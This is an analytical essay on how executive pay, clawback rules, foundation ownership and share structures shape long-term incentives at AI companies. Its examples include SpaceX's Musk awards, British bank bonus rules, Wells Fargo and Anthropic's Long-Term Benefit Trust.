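SpaceX has gone further than Meta in giving its founder control and rewards tied to distant goals. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the company listed, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). In January 2026 the board granted him a billion restricted shares, which vest only if the company reaches a series of market values and people establish a permanent colony on Mars. According to SpaceX's amended listing document, the *S-1/A*, other executives have much nearer targets.

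| Executive | Award | Target for the company | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, chief executive | 1 billion shares | Market value of $0.5 trillion to $7.5 trillion, in 15 steps | A Mars colony of at least a million people |
| Musk | 302 million shares | Market value of $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, in 12 steps | Data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year |
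| Gwynne Shotwell, president | 3.5 million options | None | Instalments from September 2027 to September 2031 |
| Bret Johnsen, finance chief | 4 million options | Each $10 billion of adjusted operating profit from 2025 to 2029 | A further year and a day in the job |

Musk's awards appear to favour the long term, in the sense that they have no deadline and he gains nothing from them by raising next quarter's earnings. The award for data centres also lengthened his wait. It replaced an xAI award that depended only on the company's value, and the board cancelled 25 million shares he had already earned under that earlier award.

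But Musk must still be working for SpaceX when the board certifies that the company has met the conditions. He was 54 when the board made the Mars award, and a colony of a million people may take many decades. Suppose that someone in his position has a 3% chance each year of dying, falling ill or losing the job. Delaying the project by a year to test it properly would reduce the expected value of the award by 3%. If skipping the tests adds less than a 3% chance of ruining the project, the award gives him a reason to skip them. Shares that he could keep after leaving would not have this effect, because he would not need to be at the company when it reached the target. A more distant target doesn't remove the pressure to hurry, and may increase it if an executive could only just reach the target before the end of a career.

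Awards that vest in steps can also encourage gambling. If SpaceX had met the Mars condition and were worth $1.9 trillion, a risky plan might have an even chance of cutting that to $1.5 trillion or raising it to $2.1 trillion, which would pass the next step. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, estimates that Musk's two awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if they vest in full, or a little over $500 a share. At a valuation of $2.1 trillion, a share might be worth about $140, so the next 67 million shares would be worth about $9 billion, and an even chance of getting them would be worth about $4.5 billion.

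The same plan reduces the company's value by $100 billion on average. Someone who already owned a tenth of SpaceX would expect to lose $10 billion on those shares, and Musk owns far more than a tenth. His existing holding should therefore outweigh the temptation to gamble for a single step, and should make the rest of the award less important than the headlines suggest.

The award's voting rights may matter more than its monetary value. Musk can vote the restricted shares now, although most or all of them may never vest. This makes him harder to remove in the meantime, regardless of how the Mars condition affects his patience.

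The conditions also reward size. The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 terawatts, so the data centres in the second award would need to be extraordinarily large. Neither award requires evidence that the AI running in them is safe. The board replaced Johnsen's target for free cash flow, which falls when a company buys equipment, with one for a measure of profit that excludes depreciation, so he now has less reason to object to expensive data centres. SpaceX will adopt the clawback policy that its stock exchange requires, but such policies address errors in financial accounts.

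Targets for market value give Musk no reason to consider harm that SpaceX doesn't pay for. The conditions could have required an independently certified safety record, or let him leave and still benefit if the company met its targets later. Either change would encourage more caution than replacing the Mars milestone with one that takes longer to reach.

### Companies that belong to foundations

A foundation-owned company has a controlling owner that can't retire or die and has no personal reasons to sell its shares. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, and the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. A foundation has no owners. Its board runs it under a charter and usually spends the company's dividends on research or other causes. Of the ownership structures with a track record, this is the most similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit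 Trust.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with others. Foundations were much more stable owners, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. The evidence concerns owners that may keep their shares for a century, unlike the evidence from the studies of vesting dates.

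*The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023), which covers Danish companies from 2003 to 2012, treats continuity of management as an expected result of long-term ownership. It notes that many people see the fall in American chief executives' average tenure from seven years to six as a sign of growing short-termism. But a foundation might keep a chief executive because it judges her work over the long term, or because no shareholder is pressing it to dismiss her for poor performance. Research on long tenures gives some reason to worry about the second possibility.

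Low borrowing and long survival are also not separate evidence, because a company with little debt is more likely to get through a bad year, whoever owns it. A foundation-owned company with little debt may also grow more slowly, because it can't sell many new shares if the foundation wants to keep control.

Founders rarely give a foundation a company that is about to fail, so foundations tend to start with survivors. Suppose young companies have a 5% chance of failing each year and established ones 1%. Over 20 years, about 36% of the young companies and 82% of the established ones would survive. If foundations owned only established companies, they would seem to be far better owners even if they had no effect on survival. Comparing companies of the same age would help, but a founder may still have chosen a foundation because she knew the business was sound.

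Tax rules also affect whether a founder chooses foundation ownership. She may transfer her shares to a foundation to spare her heirs a large tax bill, which is a greater concern when the company is profitable than when it is struggling. If the foundation's charter then forbids it to sell, its long ownership is not evidence that its board looked further ahead than other investors. In the United States, tax law generally prevents a private foundation from owning more than a fifth of a business, so most of the evidence on foundation ownership comes from northern Europe.

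In an article published by the Carlsberg Foundation, Thomsen estimates very roughly that 2,500 industrial foundations worldwide own 4,300 independent companies, or 0.002% of all companies. He reports that research generally finds these companies competitive in profitability, value and survival, and better for employees and lenders. Much of this research is his own, and foundations have helped to pay for it. In a 2019 correction, Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund the project behind their 2018 article. This funding is a reason to want confirmation from researchers with other sources of money, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

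Even if foundations do lengthen horizons, that may not protect the people whom an AI accident might hurt, because unlike employees and lenders, they have no contracts with the company. The Carlsberg Foundation has owned breweries since the 1880s, and the company still doesn't pay for most of the harm that alcohol does. A foundation whose charter required it to put the public first might behave differently, but the Danish comparisons did not test that.

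A Danish foundation owns a large part of its company and relies on the dividends, so it loses money if the company takes a foolish risk. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, which leaves them freer to put safety before profit but also gives them less to lose if they are inattentive. Danish foundations have also mostly overseen companies that borrow little and can grow slowly, while Anthropic has committed to enormous spending on computing power.

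## Deferral and clawback rules in banks and listed companies

After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments began to regulate how long bankers must wait for their bonuses and when they must give them back. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, complained in 2014 that bankers' pay had "overvalued the present and heavily discounted the future". *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) quotes this remark, then questions deferral and clawback rules as a remedy. The banks' experience with these rules is the best available guide to what similar rules might do at AI companies, although economists still disagree about how far pay caused the crisis.

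### What bankers had to lose in 2008

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two large American investment banks, collapsed in 2008. Defenders of bankers' pay pointed to Lehman's chief executive, Dick Fuld, who supposedly lost $1 billion on shares he had kept. They argued that if the prospect of losing that much had not made him careful, a longer wait for his bonus would hardly have done so.

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) adds up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers had cashed out. The ten received $491 million in cash bonuses between 2000 and 2008 and sold $1,966 million of stock, an average of about $246 million each, according to The Baseline Scenario's report of the paper's figures (*The Myth of Dick Fuld*, 2009). They lost heavily on the shares they still held but remained very rich. Executives who can cash out during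 good years have less reason to avoid a strategy that produces several good years and then a terrible one.

This shows that the executives had a motive for taking too much risk, but not that they acted on it. Both banks failed, so the study can't show whether banks that paid differently did better. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) made that comparison. It found no evidence that banks whose chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests did better in the crisis, and some evidence that they did worse. Chief executives also didn't sell shares ahead of the crisis, and the 2009 version of the paper found no evidence that they hedged against a fall in the price. They seem not to have expected the danger, and deferring pay for longer can't make executives avoid a risk they don't know about.

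Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied chief executives' share trades at 14 large American financial institutions and mostly agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues. Bhagat and Bolton recommended that bank executives receive incentive pay only in shares and options that they can't cash in until two to four years after leaving office.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An executive who sells some shares every year for eight years can end up with less at stake in a crash without foreseeing it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how well a chief executive's interests matched those of shareholders, who may want a bank to take large risks if lenders or taxpayers will bear part of the losses. A chief executive who serves such shareholders faithfully will take those risks. Similarly, making an AI executive hold more shares for longer could tie her more closely to investors who want her to go faster.

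### A £1 million bonus under the British rules

Britain introduced its pay code for banks in 2010 and has some of the most detailed rules. They apply mainly to "material risk takers", staff whose work can significantly affect the bank's risk. Barclays had 1,746 in 2020, according to Hoffmann and colleagues.

If a large British bank awards a senior manager a £1 million bonus in March 2027, the current rules in the PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration* chapter require it to hold back at least £468,000, which is 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest. The bank can release this in equal instalments over at least four years. At least half of the total bonus must be in shares or something similar, so its value falls if the bank does badly.

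While an employee waits for a deferred bonus, the bank should reduce the unpaid amount (known as malus) if there is reasonable evidence that she misbehaved or made a serious error, if the bank or her business unit does much worse financially, or if either has a serious risk management failure.

The bank can also claw back money she has already received until at least March 2034, seven years after the award. If an investigation is under way by then, the bank can extend the period to at least ten years. It must make "all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount after misbehaviour, a serious error or a failure of risk management, even if she has left. A fall in profits alone does not justify clawback. Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014) explains that the regulators considered broader grounds but narrowed them before clawback began with bonuses awarded from January 2015.

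Two less prominent rules stop bankers from avoiding cuts to their pay. The first requires them to promise not to hedge or insure against such cuts. The second applies when a bank hires someone from a rival and compensates her for the unpaid bonuses she gives up, as banks often do. Bankers could otherwise escape malus by changing jobs, so British banks must write contracts under which the new employer has to reduce or recover the replacement bonus if the old employer later decides it would have cut the original. AI companies compete hard for one another's researchers, so a deferral rule without this second provision might achieve little.

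If Ana Ruiz, the imaginary head of research, had worked under these rules, her bonus for 2029 would have stayed open to clawback until early 2037. Her model did its worst damage in 2036, five years after she left, so her employer could still have asked for the money back if it could show a serious error or a failure of risk management. Incomplete safety tests might well qualify, although the rules were written with loans and trading losses in mind.

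### Why Britain shortened the wait

Until October 2025, higher-paid senior managers had to wait much longer, receiving none of their deferred bonus before year three and the last of it after seven years. They then had to keep any shares for another six to twelve months. The table compares the old and new rules for a £1 million bonus, assuming equal instalments and ignoring the extra time bankers must keep shares.

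| Years after the award | Total released, old rules | Total released, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £400,000 | £532,000 |
| 1 | £400,000 | £649,000 |
| 2 | £400,000 | £766,000 |
| 3 | £520,000 | £883,000 |
| 4 | £640,000 | £1,000,000 |
| 7 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |

The regulators first proposed a five-year deferral period for senior managers but settled on four after a consultation that drew twenty responses, most of them in favour of looser rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) gives as reasons that shorter deferral would bring Britain closer to other countries and help its banks attract staff. Sam Woods, who runs the authority, said the changes would "cut red tape without encouraging the reckless pay structures" that contributed to the crisis, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). The regulators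 also hoped that banks would go back to paying more in bonuses and less in salary, because a bank can cut a bonus much faster than a salary.

One of the authority's reasons was how long it had taken to discover the bad outcomes of decisions at British banks in recent years. Less than half came to light within three years, and about 70% within four. This counted against one respondent's argument for a three-year wait, which was that most problems appear by then. Few regulators in any industry have tried to match the length of a pay rule to the time damage takes to appear.

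The figure overstates the protection four years gives, because the bank releases the money gradually. If a problem surfaces three and a half years after the award, the bank has only £117,000 of the £1 million left to cancel. It can also cut bonuses awarded in later years, and the regulators expect it to freeze payments during an investigation. These measures work better against a manager who has stayed than against one who has left. For the 30% of problems that take more than four years to surface, the bank has to rely on clawback or on later bonuses.

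Nobody can make the same measurement for AI yet, but AI companies could start collecting the data by recording when they approved each model, when they discovered each serious flaw, and whether the people responsible were still owed deferred shares at the time.

### What triggers the American rule

The United States has a clawback rule for listed companies in every industry, but it covers a much narrower set of failures. Congress called for the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, adopted it as Rule 10D-1 in 2022. Stock exchanges then had to require every listed company to adopt a clawback policy. Companies had until 1 December 2023, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation final rule adopted*.

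A company must use the policy when it has to restate its accounts, that is, correct figures it has already published. This includes a "little r" restatement, which corrects an error that was too small to matter in earlier years but would distort this year's accounts if the company left it alone or corrected it all at once (Mayer Brown, 2022). The company looks back over the three financial years before the date on which it had to restate. It works out how much less its current and former executive officers would have received if the figures had been right, and recovers the difference.

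Suppose a chief executive received a $3 million bonus because profits beat a target, but the corrected profits would have earned her only $2 million. The company must recover the extra $1 million from her even if a junior accountant made the mistake and she couldn't have known about it. The text of the rule, which PwC reproduces, also forbids the company to compensate her for the loss. These terms make the rule hard to evade, even for a board that would rather not confront its chief executive.

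But a safety failure doesn't trigger the rule. If an AI company releases a dangerous model and correctly reports the revenue from it, its executives keep their pay because the accounts are accurate. This holds even if a catastrophe wipes out the next year's profits.

| | British clawback for bankers | US Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have to repay | Material risk takers at larger banks | Current and former executive officers of listed companies |
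| Trigger | Misbehaviour, serious error or a serious failure of risk management | A restatement of the accounts |
| Period | 7 years from the award, or at least 10 for some senior managers | 3 financial years before the restatement |
| Personal fault | The bank considers how responsible the person was | Makes no difference |
| Amount | Some or all of the bonus | Only the excess over what the correct figures would have earned |

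Even a restatement would not trigger recovery of most pay at a typical AI company, because the rule covers only pay that depends on a financial measure such as profit or the share price. Restricted stock units that vest simply because the executive stays in her job are exempt, so none of Ana's 40,000 units would be at risk. A company may write a broader policy that covers safety, as some proposals for AI developers recommend, but the rule doesn't require it.

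Boeing shows how this gap can matter. Two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He received no severance pay and forfeited some unvested shares, but left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. Rule 10D-1 did not exist then, but it would have made no difference because the crashes did not make Boeing's earlier accounts wrong.

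### Recovering money from Wells Fargo's executives

Employees of Wells Fargo spent years opening accounts customers had not asked for, because managers had set sales targets that were almost impossible to meet honestly. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million over as many as two million such accounts. Customers had paid only a few million dollars in fees on them, and the bank never had to restate its financial statements, so a rule like 10D-1 would have recovered nothing. The board instead used its own powers to cut executives' pay for misconduct and damage to the bank's reputation.

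Later that month the board cancelled $41 million of unvested shares held by the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. In April 2017, after a six-month investigation, it cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options and demanded back $28 million that Stumpf had received in March 2016 from shares granted in 2013. The total for the two was about $135 million, one of the largest recoveries in banking.

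In this case, deferring pay mattered more than the right to claw it back. Only the last $28 million was money that an executive had already received. The bank still controlled the other $107 million, nearly 80% of the total, and could cancel it. If Stumpf and Tolstedt had been free to cash in everything a few years earlier, as the executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman were, the board would have had to pursue them for the money, possibly in court.

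The Wells Fargo case shows how slowly a board can act. The bank had found signs of the problem as early as 2002, and in 2013 the Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure to sell. The board cut Stumpf's pay only after the fine, a week after senators questioned him in public. Companies rarely want to announce that their leaders should give back money, so a British-style rule that depends on the employer's judgement has the same weakness. Discretion can also let a company use its power over pay against the wrong people, as when OpenAI threatened the vested equity of departing employees.

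Other large recoveries have also followed public scandals. In 2020 Goldman Sachs said it would cancel or recover $174 million of current and former executives' pay over its work for 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund from which officials and financiers stole billions of dollars. Government enforcement has been slow too. A 2002 law let the SEC recover pay from chief executives and finance chiefs after a restatement caused by misconduct, but the agency waited until 2009 to use it against an executive it had not accused of personal wrongdoing.

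A clawback that companies seldom use might still deter misconduct. Many American companies adopted one voluntarily before Rule 10D-1, and deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013) found that their financial reporting improved afterwards. But Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that companies with new clawback policies manipulated their accounts less and made up for it by changing business decisions, for example by cutting research to raise profits. Companies that choose to adopt a clawback may differ from those that don't, so neither result is conclusive. Still, finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues that they were far more willing to cut spending than to change an accounting assumption, which fits the second result. At an AI company, a clawback that covers only accounting errors could make cutting safety tests a more attractive way to raise profits.

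### Did the rules make banks safer?

In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) measured how systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one company spreads through the whole financial system, changed after Britain introduced its pay code in 2010. It rose at both banks and other British companies, but less at the banks. This finding is closer to the question about AI than the studies of vesting dates are, because people outside the bank bear much of the harm when its failure spreads.

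An earlier version of the study covered 2,470 executives at 532 British companies from 2006 to 2012. Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016) reports that the new rules generally reduced risk-taking, measured by how much companies borrowed and how sharply their share prices moved. But more chief executives voluntarily left British banks than other British companies, and pay contracts became more complicated.

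Regulators changed many things after the crisis, including banks' capital requirements. Companies outside banking did not face those changes, so they are an imperfect comparison. Yerramilli (2025) raises this problem of "confounding effects" in presenting research on Britain's later removal of its cap on bonuses. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) goes further and says there is no empirical evidence that pay restrictions are necessary or sufficient to reduce bank risk. But a rule can help without being necessary or sufficient, and Kleymenova and Tuna provide some evidence that this one did.

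Banks also changed the parts of pay that the rules did not cover. In 2016 Britain lengthened the minimum deferral period from three years to five or seven for some senior bankers but not for others at the same banks. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) compared the two groups at five banks. Total pay rose about 3% more for the bankers whose deferral period was lengthened, which was roughly £30,000 a year on their average pay of £943,000.

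Part of the extra pay probably compensated the bankers for the delay. Sakalauskaite and Harris estimate that, at an interest rate of 4%, spreading half of a bonus over seven years instead of three reduces its value by about 1.75%. That is less than the extra pay, so the banks may also have compensated them for the greater chance of losing the money. The data can't rule out that some of the bankers earned more because they were promoted that year.

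The banks also reduced the amount they held back voluntarily. Before the change, they deferred an average of 4.7% of the affected bankers' bonuses beyond the legal minimum, and a year later they deferred 2.2%. Most of the intended change still took effect, since the total share deferred fell only from 55% to 53% and the bankers now waited at least two years longer for it.

The cap, which limited bonuses to at most twice fixed pay, seems to have led to more avoidance. Fixed pay rose about 5% faster for bankers close to the limit, while their total pay did not clearly change. A bank can't cancel or claw back a salary under these rules, so the cap may have left those bankers with less to lose if their decisions went wrong. Britain removed the cap in 2023.

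### When compulsory deferral backfires

Hoffmann and colleagues built a model of how shareholders respond when a regulator makes bankers wait longer for their bonuses. In it, nobody can observe whether a manager works hard at controlling risk, but more care makes the bank less likely to fail for years afterwards. The best contract pays her a bonus at a later date if the bank has not failed by then. A later date gives a better indication of how careful she was, but she is impatient, so a delayed bonus has to be larger to be worth as much to her.

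Shareholders set the manager's pay contract, and they want her to take less care than society does. They expect the government to rescue the bank's lenders in a crisis, so the bank can borrow cheaply however risky it is. The manager isn't going against the shareholders' wishes when she takes large risks. Requiring a longer wait before her bonus is paid doesn't change what the shareholders want, and they can still adjust her salary and the size of her bonus to get as much or as little care as they like.

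A minimum deferral period changes how much it costs shareholders to get each level of care from a manager. Suppose they would choose to pay her after three years if they wanted ordinary care and after five years if they wanted great care. A four-year minimum makes only ordinary care more expensive, so some shareholders will switch to great care. Hoffmann and colleagues show that a moderate minimum reliably has this effect when the manager could earn a lot elsewhere. Her other offers then determine how much her pay must be worth in total, and the only way to give her a stronger reason to be careful is to pay her later.

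If the manager's other offers are poor, shareholders can also encourage more care by paying her a bigger bonus, and a long delay makes big bonuses especially expensive. Suppose ordinary care requires a bonus of $2 million after three years, and great care requires $6 million. The extra care costs $4 million, and shareholders who value it at $5 million will pay for it. Then suppose a regulator makes her wait ten years. If each year of delay makes a bonus worth 10% less to her, the bonuses must rise to about $4.2 million and $12.5 million to have the same effect. The extra care now costs over $8 million, so the shareholders settle for ordinary care and the bank becomes riskier.

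The example ignores what shareholders learn from waiting seven more years, which has the opposite effect. But in the full model, the cost of delaying large bonuses always outweighs the value of that information if the compulsory wait is long enough, even for managers with excellent offers elsewhere. Adding a clawback on bonuses doesn't help, because the contract already makes the bonus depend on the bank's survival until the payment date. Shareholders can also move money from the bonus into salary, which the clawback doesn't cover. For managers with good outside offers, a clawback that also covered salaries could prevent the rule from backfiring.

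The model's central assumption is that any rule forcing shareholders to change their preferred contract makes them worse off. This is open to doubt. In an earlier version of their paper, Kleymenova and Tuna found that shares in the affected British financial companies rose 5% in the three days around the announcement of the stricter rules. Perhaps shareholders already wanted longer deferral periods, but each bank feared losing staff if it imposed them alone. A rule that binds every competitor would solve that problem, and AI companies may be in a similar position.

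Leading researchers and executives at AI companies have many lucrative offers, so by this theory a moderate compulsory wait is more likely to help there than in most industries. A twenty-year ban on selling shares might do harm. The theory applies to a board that hires and pays a manager, and is of little use for a founder with enough votes to choose the board that sets her pay.

Hoffmann and colleagues would start with capital rules, which make a bank's owners put up more of their own money. Owners with more to lose will write more careful contracts themselves, and they know more about their staff than a regulator does. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend compulsory deferral only as a supplement where governments can't make capital rules strict enough. The nearest equivalents for AI are minimum assets and compulsory insurance, which would cover only a small part of damage in the trillions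 of dollars. This seems to leave a larger role for pay rules, but in the model, deferral alone can produce the best achievable level of care only when the owners' interests are already close to society's. The owners of an AI company that could cause a catastrophe many times larger than its own value may have interests very far from society's.

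## What Anthropic's legal documents provide

Rules on bankers' pay are meant to change the incentives of the people a bank hires, but they leave its owners in charge. Anthropic has instead tried to limit what its owners can do. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the investors who bought them got almost no say in running the company. They paid $83 a share, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had first proposed. The press calculated the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion.

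The listing documents show who has the control that these investors lack. They include the October 2026 registration statement, a new charter and the final prospectus from November. Anthropic also filed the agreement that governs its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which critics had long wanted to read. Less than three weeks before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, had called on the company to publish the agreement.

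### Five classes of share

An ordinary share gives its owner both a part of the profits and a vote. Anthropic has divided these rights among five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Part of the profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
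| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |

The general vote decides most shareholder matters, including who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote, however many shares Anthropic sells later, so the founders can outvote all public investors combined. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public investors generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

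Anthropic's largest business partners have no votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon's stake exceeds the 12% cap mentioned in an October report on Anthropic's contracts, so the cap may count different shares. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, but the new votes still fall within the public's 49.9%.

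Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company's outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Since February 2026, the trustees have had the right to elect four of seven.

Some early coverage overstated what the trustees can do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article that appeared just before the filing, described the trust as able to stop company decisions. But as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose directors, and the directors are the ones who can stop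 a decision. Anthropic's scaling policy does give the trustees one direct say, over risk reports that rely heavily on the danger from rivals' models, but that right comes from company policy, not the trust's shares.

### When the founders and the trust disagree

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model in two weeks, and the trustees think its safety tests are inadequate. The trustees can advise against the release, but they need the board to stop it.

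Anthropic had six of its seven directors when it filed in October. The trust had chosen three of them: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; its president, Daniela Amodei, who is his sister; and the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned, presumably over a conflict of interest.

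The empty seat mattered because, as loops notes, the charter in force in early October let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split three to three over the release, Dario Amodei could have decided it, even though the trust was entitled to a majority. The trustees could have removed this risk at any time by filling the seat.

When all seven board seats are filled, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. But the trust has less control over one of its four seats. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a TechCrunch report on this "designated" director. If the trustees choose someone for the seat, or want to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

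In the example, suppose the designated director sides with the executives and the board votes four to three for the release. The trustees try to replace her, the committee refuses, and the employees vote to keep her. The release then goes ahead. The founders can defeat the trust by winning over the designated director, the committee and the staff, even without most of its directors.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, which may challenge the trust's choices. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that have a controlling shareholder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. That power is therefore the legal reason a founder can sit on the committee.

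It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Some know more about the model than any trustee and may be more worried about it. But employees who own shares would also gain from a successful release, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive when the board dismissed him in 2023. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), employees lose their voting shares if they join a rival, so anyone who has already left for one in protest would have no vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

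The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them elect or remove the trust's directors, and four directors acting together can dismiss the chief executive. A public company whose founder controls every board seat, such as Meta, has no comparable check.

Changing the board's mind takes time because the trustees may need to find a candidate, get past the committee and win a vote of the staff, while a company can decide on a release within days. The trust therefore has more influence over who will judge next year's models than over this month's release. That could work well against a slow decline in safety standards, but it offers less protection against a single damaging decision.

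### When the founders disagree with one another, or leave

A majority of the founders who remain must also agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose all seven founders remain and shareholders are voting on a proposal to publish more safety tests. Three founders support it, three oppose it and one abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes go against the proposal, 70% of the Class F votes do too, and it fails.

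A split among the founders would thus give ordinary investors control of the general vote. Founders who have worked together for years are most likely to split over something as serious as whether to stop training a dangerous model, so investors could gain this control when the decision matters most. But they would gain only the power to fill three board seats and decide shareholder proposals. The trust would still elect the other four directors.

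The rule can also concentrate power as founders leave. Four founders can direct the Class F votes while all seven remain, but two are enough if only three remain. Those two might own less than 3% of the company and could still choose three of its directors.

The Class F share ends once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the share would more likely than not have ended after ten years. At 5% a year, that would take about twenty years. A serious quarrel or a rival's offer could lead several founders to leave at once, which would end the share sooner.

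Public investors would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The board would also be harder for them to change, because Anthropic plans to divide it into three groups of similar size, with each director serving three years. An investor with enough votes could therefore replace only some of the directors in any one year. Most large American companies have given up this system because it makes directors slower to respond to shareholders. Anthropic wants it for much the same reason, and KSL links the plan to the company's fear of AI falling into the wrong hands.

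The trust's Class T share has no end date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Anthropic has also planned for someone else acquiring the share. Its directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". However, the new holder could choose directors with a very different idea of what those provisions require.

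### Who chooses the trustees, and who can overrule them

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Anthropic describes this as choosing "in consultation with the company". Management can argue against a candidate, but the trustees decide.

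Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms. Unlike a chief executive, who has to satisfy a board to be renewed, a trustee has to satisfy only the other trustees. The trustees have no shares or quarterly targets, so a one-year term need not make them impatient. But it could make a trustee reluctant to disagree with her colleagues, who can presumably let her term lapse without giving a reason.

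In practice the trustees have changed quickly. By late October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained of the five who started in 2023, and two of his three colleagues had joined since June. The trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, in January 2026. He was still a trustee when Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, but was missing from Lichtenberg's list by October, so he served for less than ten months. Jay Kreps, the director who resigned in May, had been on the board for two years.

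High turnover weakens a body that has to notice gradual change. A trustee who stays for ten months might read only two or three risk reports, and so may not notice that a promised test has disappeared.

The original trust agreement also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose over time. Anthropic's lawyers presented the provision as a safeguard because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

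The charter gives more protection. Under the version in force in early October 2026, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes, as loops found. Shareholders therefore can't abolish the trustees' rights that way without the trustees' agreement. Changing the trust agreement would be easier, and the listing affects who could do it. Amazon and Google have no general vote, and public investors can't outvote the founders. The early critics worried most about impatient investors, but after the listing the founders seem a likelier source of any challenge to the trust.

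According to the lawyers' 2023 account, if the trustees neglect their duties, the company can act, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. People injured in an AI accident have no such right. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, similarly lets only shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this weakness as one of the company's reasons for creating the trust. The trustees were supposed to supply the accountability that the legal form lacks. Yet the outsiders who can enforce the trust are investors, who have little reason to complain if the trustees allow a profitable risk.

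### What the founders own

Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million, according to a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). A 1% move in the share price changes the value of his holding by about $200 million, eleven times his 2025 pay.

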